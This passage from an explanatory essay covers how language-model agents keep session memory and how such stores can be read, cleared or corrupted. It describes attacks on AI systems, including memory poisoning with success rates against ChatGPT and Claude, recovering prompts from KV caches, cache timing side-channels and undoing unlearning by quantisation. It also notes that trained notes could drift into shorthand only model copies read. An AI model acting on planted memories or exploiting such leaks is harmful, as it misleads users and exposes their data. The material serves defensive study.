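These methods all leave open what should happen to a store when it fills up or the session ends. McClelland and colleagues' theory of the hippocampus suggests moving the store's contents into weights that change more slowly, and Google has turned this idea into a training procedure.

The procedure builds on Nested Learning, which *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) describes as treating a model as a set of smaller learning problems inside one another. In the resulting architecture, Hope, attention is followed by a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different rates. One might change every 1,000 tokens and the next every 10,000. But each update to a fast block can overwrite something the slower block has not yet learned.

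Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, pause the model just before that happens. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented the method in October 2026. It first consolidates:

1. The software computes the fast block's next weights but does not apply them yet.
2. It adds a small group of new weights to the slower block.
3. It trains only these new weights, so that the model with the updated fast block behaves like the model before the update. The training text comes from the model itself.
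4. It applies the update and clears the small additions that earlier sleeps had made to the fast block.

The slower block therefore grows instead of overwriting what it already stores. In the second phase, "dreaming", the model writes practice texts about what it has recently read, sometimes with an unrelated part of the network switched on to encourage new combinations. The software fine-tunes a copy of the model on each promising text and rewards the model when the text improves the copy's answers.

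To test forgetting, Behrouz and colleagues taught models to translate two languages absent from their training data, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model that learned only from its prompt lost most of what it had gained. Hope retained more with each additional level of consolidation, and with three levels it scored nearly as well as when it learned each language alone. Cartridges and ordinary fine-tuning each did worse than prompting on at least one of the languages. The test covered a sequence of only two languages, though, and a week with one user would require many more rounds of sleep.

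A test on encyclopaedia passages separates the two phases. The models read the passages and later answered questions without them:

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the passages | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL, an earlier method that writes its own practice texts | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Sleep with dreaming | 48.9% | 46.2% |

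Most of the improvement comes from the practice texts, which SEAL already had. This fits O'Neill and colleagues' results with varied examples. Even the best method answers fewer than half of the questions, so a user who told the model something on Monday could not rely on it to recall that the next day.

### Cortex

Cortex, from ByteDance, also has the model write its own practice material, but it transfers the prompt's effect on the model directly into the weights. The model is given a text in its prompt, then writes and answers questions for which the text might be useful. A copy without the text in its prompt learns to give the same probabilities for each token as the original and to have similar activations in every layer. Training changes only newly added weights in the feed-forward layers.

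In the version called Structural, each new fact adds one channel to every layer, which is roughly like adding a row to the feed-forward memory that Geva and colleagues described. For a model with 14 billion parameters, each fact adds 740,000 weights, or about 1.5 megabytes at two bytes per weight.

Zhang and colleagues taught this model 50 facts in sequence. After each one, the software deleted the source text but kept the practice questions, which the model answered again during later updates to retain the earlier facts. At the end, the model recovered 88.9 per cent of the benefit of having the facts in its prompt, down from 91.3 per cent measured right after each fact was added. It kept 99.8 per cent of its original performance on general knowledge and mathematics. The best of five older editing methods recovered 28.5 per cent of the benefit of having the facts in the prompt.

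That is a much better result than O'Neill and colleagues got with twenty facts, though the two experiments used different models, facts and scoring. It suggests that a model need not forget facts stored in its weights if each fact gets new weights and the model keeps practising the old facts. But the practice questions are themselves a record of the session, and the list grows with every fact. Fifty facts are also few compared with what comes up in a week of work.

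Results on more complicated material were mixed. When the model learned the documentation of 15 new software packages together, Cortex recovered 45 to 80 per cent of the benefit, depending on the model and version. On simulated household tasks, one updated model did better than it had with the written advice in its prompt, recovering 128 to 133 per cent of the benefit. However, it kept only about 88 per cent of its other abilities. On simulated customer service, one version of Cortex recovered 38.5 per cent, and the other left the model worse than before.

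Teaching three models to refuse questions about certain people lowered their scores on closely related questions by roughly 9 to 20 points out of 100, but lowered their scores on a general reasoning test by at most 3.3 points. A test of general abilities could therefore fail to show that learning about Heron had damaged what the model knew about the backup server.

### What compression keeps and loses

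Compression works best on information that helps with many later predictions. TTT-E2E can learn the subject and style of a book because thousands of tokens push the weights in the same direction. A name that appears once pushes them only slightly, and forgetting it barely changes the loss. If the user and the model had used the name Heron all week, a compressed store would probably have learned it. Such a store is least suited to keeping the remark that payroll runs at six, because nothing marks it as important until someone is about to restart the server.

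The 200 alarms are a better fit. Each decision would change the weights a little, and the changes that the decisions have in common would add up. The household tasks provide some support, because the model learned from records of successful attempts and then did well in new situations. But Cortex also had written summaries of what had worked, and the researchers had already removed the failed attempts. None of the experiments above tests whether a model can work out a user's unstated rule from one pass through the user's decisions.

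For the Heron project, a compressed store would therefore be more useful alongside an exact store than as a replacement for it. The exact store could hold Monday's sentence in a few kilobytes at most, and the model could use its updated weights to judge the alarms.

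## Reading, clearing and corrupting a session store

Any store that keeps the name Heron from Monday to Thursday will also keep other things from that week. Suppose the user pasted a password into the chat on Monday, and on Tuesday the agent read a web page that contained a false claim. The user may want to check what the store holds, remove the password, keep it from other customers and stop the false claim from affecting later work. How far that is possible depends on the kind of store:

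| | Text notes and transcripts | Stored keys and values | Weights trained on the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a person read it? | Yes, while the notes are in ordinary language | Not directly, but software can often recover the text | No, a person can only question the model |
| Can the user delete one item with certainty? | Yes, if the software finds every copy | Only by recomputing everything after it, unless the store encodes passages separately | Only by repeating the training without it |
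| Can it leak to another user? | Yes, if the software searches the wrong account | Yes, and response times can give away a shared cache | Yes, if users share the weights |
| Can one planted falsehood affect later behaviour? | Yes, often | Yes | Probably, and it would be hard to find |

### What a person can read

A user who opens a notes file can see the name Heron and correct it if it is wrong. Training may make notes harder to read and correct. To improve a model's notes, a developer could let a fresh copy of the model work from them, reward notes that raise the copy's score and penalise long ones. Because this reward doesn't depend on people understanding the notes, the model might drift into a dense shorthand that only its copies can follow. So far this is only a worry. In the ContextFact experiments, models could use one another's text memories with little loss, which suggests that those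 memories were still in ordinary language. Developers could help keep notes in ordinary language by having people or other models work from them during training.

Storing text as keys and values does not conceal it well. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost never give a transformer exactly the same final vector. The exceptions require weight values that random initialization and gradient descent have zero probability of reaching. They found no match in about five billion comparisons between prompts. They also wrote a program that reconstructs a prompt from its activations, given the model's weights. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 small without an error, in 28 seconds on average.

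Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) did much the same with keys and values in *Shadow in the Cache*. They recovered almost every word of 1,000 real chat messages from the cache of a single layer, using the model's weights and some prior measurements of that model. A provider could therefore show users the text behind such a store even after losing the transcript. This might not work for stores that merge tokens. Memory Sparse Attention, for example, averages 64 tokens into one entry, which may destroy the wording.

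A retrieval trace like the one in the Grothendieck example is more convenient for checking a single answer. In *Going Beyond RAG*, Klett (2024) also had the software retrieve more memories for words where the model's predictions were uncertain, which changed its answer from 1993 to the correct year, 1971.

A trace doesn't show whether the answer depended on the listed tokens or what their vectors contained. A vector carries information from earlier text, so the vector for a highlighted word in Wednesday's log file may have supplied a name the model read on Monday.

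Weights trained on a session have no entries to list. The user can question the model, but a wrong answer doesn't prove that a fact is gone, since O'Neill and colleagues found traces of facts that their model could no longer recall.

### Deleting one item

Emptying a whole external memory is easy, as Wu and colleagues noted in 2022. Deleting only the line with the user's password, while keeping the rest of the week's memory, is harder.

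In a text store, the difficulty is finding every copy. The password may be in the transcript, the search index, the agent's notes, a summary and one of the agent's replies. Searching for the exact string will find most of these, but not a note like "the dog's name plus 1987".

If the store holds keys and values, deleting the password's own entries is not enough, because the entries for later tokens also depend on the password. In *KVEraser*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted two numbers with the same label in a long text, tried several ways of deleting the first, and asked the model for the number. Removing the first number's entries, telling the model to ignore it and recomputing 15 per cent of the later text were all unreliable. Recomputing everything after the deleted passage is exact but slow. For a password from Monday morning, it would mean recomputing nearly three million tokens.

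KVEraser replaces the deleted entries with new ones, computed by a small trained adapter to counteract the passage's influence on the rest of the cache. It nearly matched full recomputation on the planted numbers, in texts of up to 32,000 tokens. It was less accurate on questions about long documents, but full recomputation took 2.9 to 4.4 times as long. That makes it useful for stopping a wrong fact from affecting answers. I wouldn't rely on it to remove a password, because the later entries still reflect the deleted text. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues suggests that such entries could in principle be used to identify that text, although their paper leaves an efficient method to future work.

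A store can avoid this problem by encoding each block of text separately and combining the blocks only when the model reads from it. *Memory as a Cache* (Wang and Liu, 2026) describes one such design, SMem. Deleting a block from SMem leaves exactly the memory that would exist if the model had never encoded that block. Across 100 random orders of edits, the results were bit-for-bit identical.

This design makes the model somewhat weaker. Its perplexity was between 4.7 per cent better and 2.8 per cent worse than that of a transformer of the same size with the same kind of position encoding, but a transformer with rotary encoding, which is more common today, did 7.4 to 8.5 per cent better. Separate encoding did the most harm to words whose meaning depended on an earlier block, as in "call it Heron", though the layers that read the memory could make up for it. Memory Sparse Attention also processes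 each document separately, so software should be able to delete a whole document from it exactly.

Even a correct deletion can fail if it reaches only one part of the software. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) studied agents that had to send a sensitive file to an approved recipient. Earlier in the session, each agent had read a text that named somebody else. The application had then rejected that step and removed it from the transcript, but kept the old KV cache. The agent sent the file to the wrong recipient in 25 of 63 tests, the same 25 as when the text was still in its prompt.

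Two of the seven models failed all nine of their tests and three failed none, with no clear relation to size. Rebuilding the cache from the cleaned transcript prevented every failure. Ordinary prompt caching doesn't have this problem, because it reuses entries only for text that the new request contains. A session store that outlasts its text would have this problem unless the software updates the store and the text together.

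### Deleting a fact from weights

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model's trained weights, but it often only hides that knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites several studies in which models revealed supposedly forgotten information when researchers rephrased or translated a question.

Rounding the weights can also restore unlearned knowledge. According to *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026), an earlier study recovered up to 83 per cent of it by storing the weights at 4 bits each, which many people do anyway to save memory. In a model with 8 billion parameters, unlearning by gradient descent typically moves each weight by about a millionth. The gap between neighbouring 4-bit values is about 800 times larger, so rounding cancels most of the change. Rounding affects newer methods less. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery after rounding, and *Fast Unlearning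 at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that memorisation stayed fairly low.

These results concern knowledge from ordinary training. A provider that keeps separate weights for each session can erase everything learned in a session by deleting its weights and going back to the starting weights, which is as certain as emptying a cache. To delete only the password, the provider could restore the weights from just before the user pasted it and repeat the later training. Like recomputing a cache, this requires the transcript. Cortex gives each fact its own added weights, but deleting the password's weights may not be enough. The model keeps practising old facts while it learns new ones, so weights added later may have learned the password as well.

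### How long providers keep a store

*Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports that providers say they keep cached prompts for between about five minutes and 24 hours, although DeepSeek's documentation allows for a few days. Saved text can last longer. Codex, for example, keeps its automatic memories for 90 days. Users have the most direct control over files such as AGENTS.md, which they edit themselves.

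Each of these periods covers only one store, so a user who wants the password gone would need to know what happens to each of the transcript, the notes, the cache and any weights trained on them.

### Leaks between users

A model processes cached text faster than new text, so if customers share a cache, a quick response can reveal that somebody else recently sent the same text. As *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains, serving software traditionally looks up entries by their content, regardless of who is asking.

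In September and October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers for prompt caching (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). They detected it at eight, seven of which shared a cache among all customers for at least one model. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for an embedding model. For its chat model, they found sharing only within an organisation. After they informed the providers, at least five made changes.

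According to Sun and Xiao, commercial providers now separate caches by organisation, workspace or account. This does not protect people who reach a model through a reseller that sends all its customers' requests from one account. Some researchers have proposed keeping a shared cache and delaying fast responses so that they look slow. Sun and Xiao showed that this fails, because the time saved lets other waiting requests finish earlier, and an attacker can observe those instead. On a server running at up to half its capacity, an attacker needed only one attempt to tell whether a text of at least 256 tokens was in the cache. The attack was at least 98 percentage points more likely to answer "yes" when the text was cached than when it wasn't.

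An outsider can use this leak only to confirm a guess. A cache matches text from the first token onwards, so the outsider would have to guess everything before "Heron" as well as the name.

*Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that giving users separate caches delayed the first token of the answer by 2 to 9 per cent for a model with 13 billion parameters and by 8 to 39 per cent for one with 70 billion. *CachePrune* (2026) proposes sharing only the entries that aren't sensitive, but Sun and Xiao note that any entries still shared can be detected. Separation is the easy choice for a session store, because no other customer has the same week of work and sharing would save almost nothing.

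Someone who obtains the stored keys and values doesn't need to guess the text. Luo and colleagues partially recovered it when they had only the weights of the base model that the target was built from, and failed with an unrelated model. They propose scrambling the cache reversibly, which usually added less than 1 per cent to response times. However, *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) reports recovering all the tokens, though not necessarily in order, from mixed and shuffled caches in tests on eleven public models.

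Ordinary encryption is the obvious alternative, but Luo and colleagues reject it as too slow for caches of tens or hundreds of gigabytes. That objection is weaker for a store that takes less than a gigabyte per million tokens and is on disk most of the time.

### Planted memories

An agent may save false or malicious content, for example from a web page, and later treat it as something it knows. Researchers call this memory poisoning. In early experiments, researchers reported planting a memory in over 95 per cent of attempts and changing the agent's behaviour in over 70 per cent on most datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that the conditions were largely idealised.

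Attacks still succeeded often in later tests. In *MemPoison* (2026), planted memories shifted 55 to 67 per cent of the responses of ten undefended agents towards what the attacker wanted. The same agents scored 91 to 97 per cent on their tasks without planted memories, so competence gave them little protection. Content from tools and other agents did more damage than content through the user.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) also tested products that people use. ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each saved the planted memory in 24 of 25 cases. Whether it mattered later depended mostly on the next request:

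| | Related requests | Unrelated requests |
|---|---|---|
| Agent retrieves the planted memory | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Attack succeeds from start to finish, general behaviour | 41–74% | 0–1% |
| Attack succeeds from start to finish, agent actions | 3–66% | 0–5% |

Both models are now several versions old, so current products may do better or worse.

The figures for unrelated requests are low because a search that misses the remark about payroll when the user asks for an update also misses most planted memories. A store that works like attention, checking every entry for every token, might find both. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes the same conflict in text stores, where saving and retrieving more improves performance on long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities.

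*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) finds little work on defences against planted memory entries, and existing protections against malicious instructions in prompts only partly cover the problem. Filters for suspicious content did not stop the early attacks, because the planted entries looked harmless and plausible.

Since a false memory can look like a true one, it may help more to record where each memory came from. An agent could then use a claim from a web page to answer a question but not to decide where to send a file. With a text store, the user can also find the claim and delete it. With stored keys and values, the software could label each entry with its source, but entries computed after the agent read the page may contain the claim and be labeled with a different source. Training the weights on the session would mix the claim with everything else the agent learned that week.
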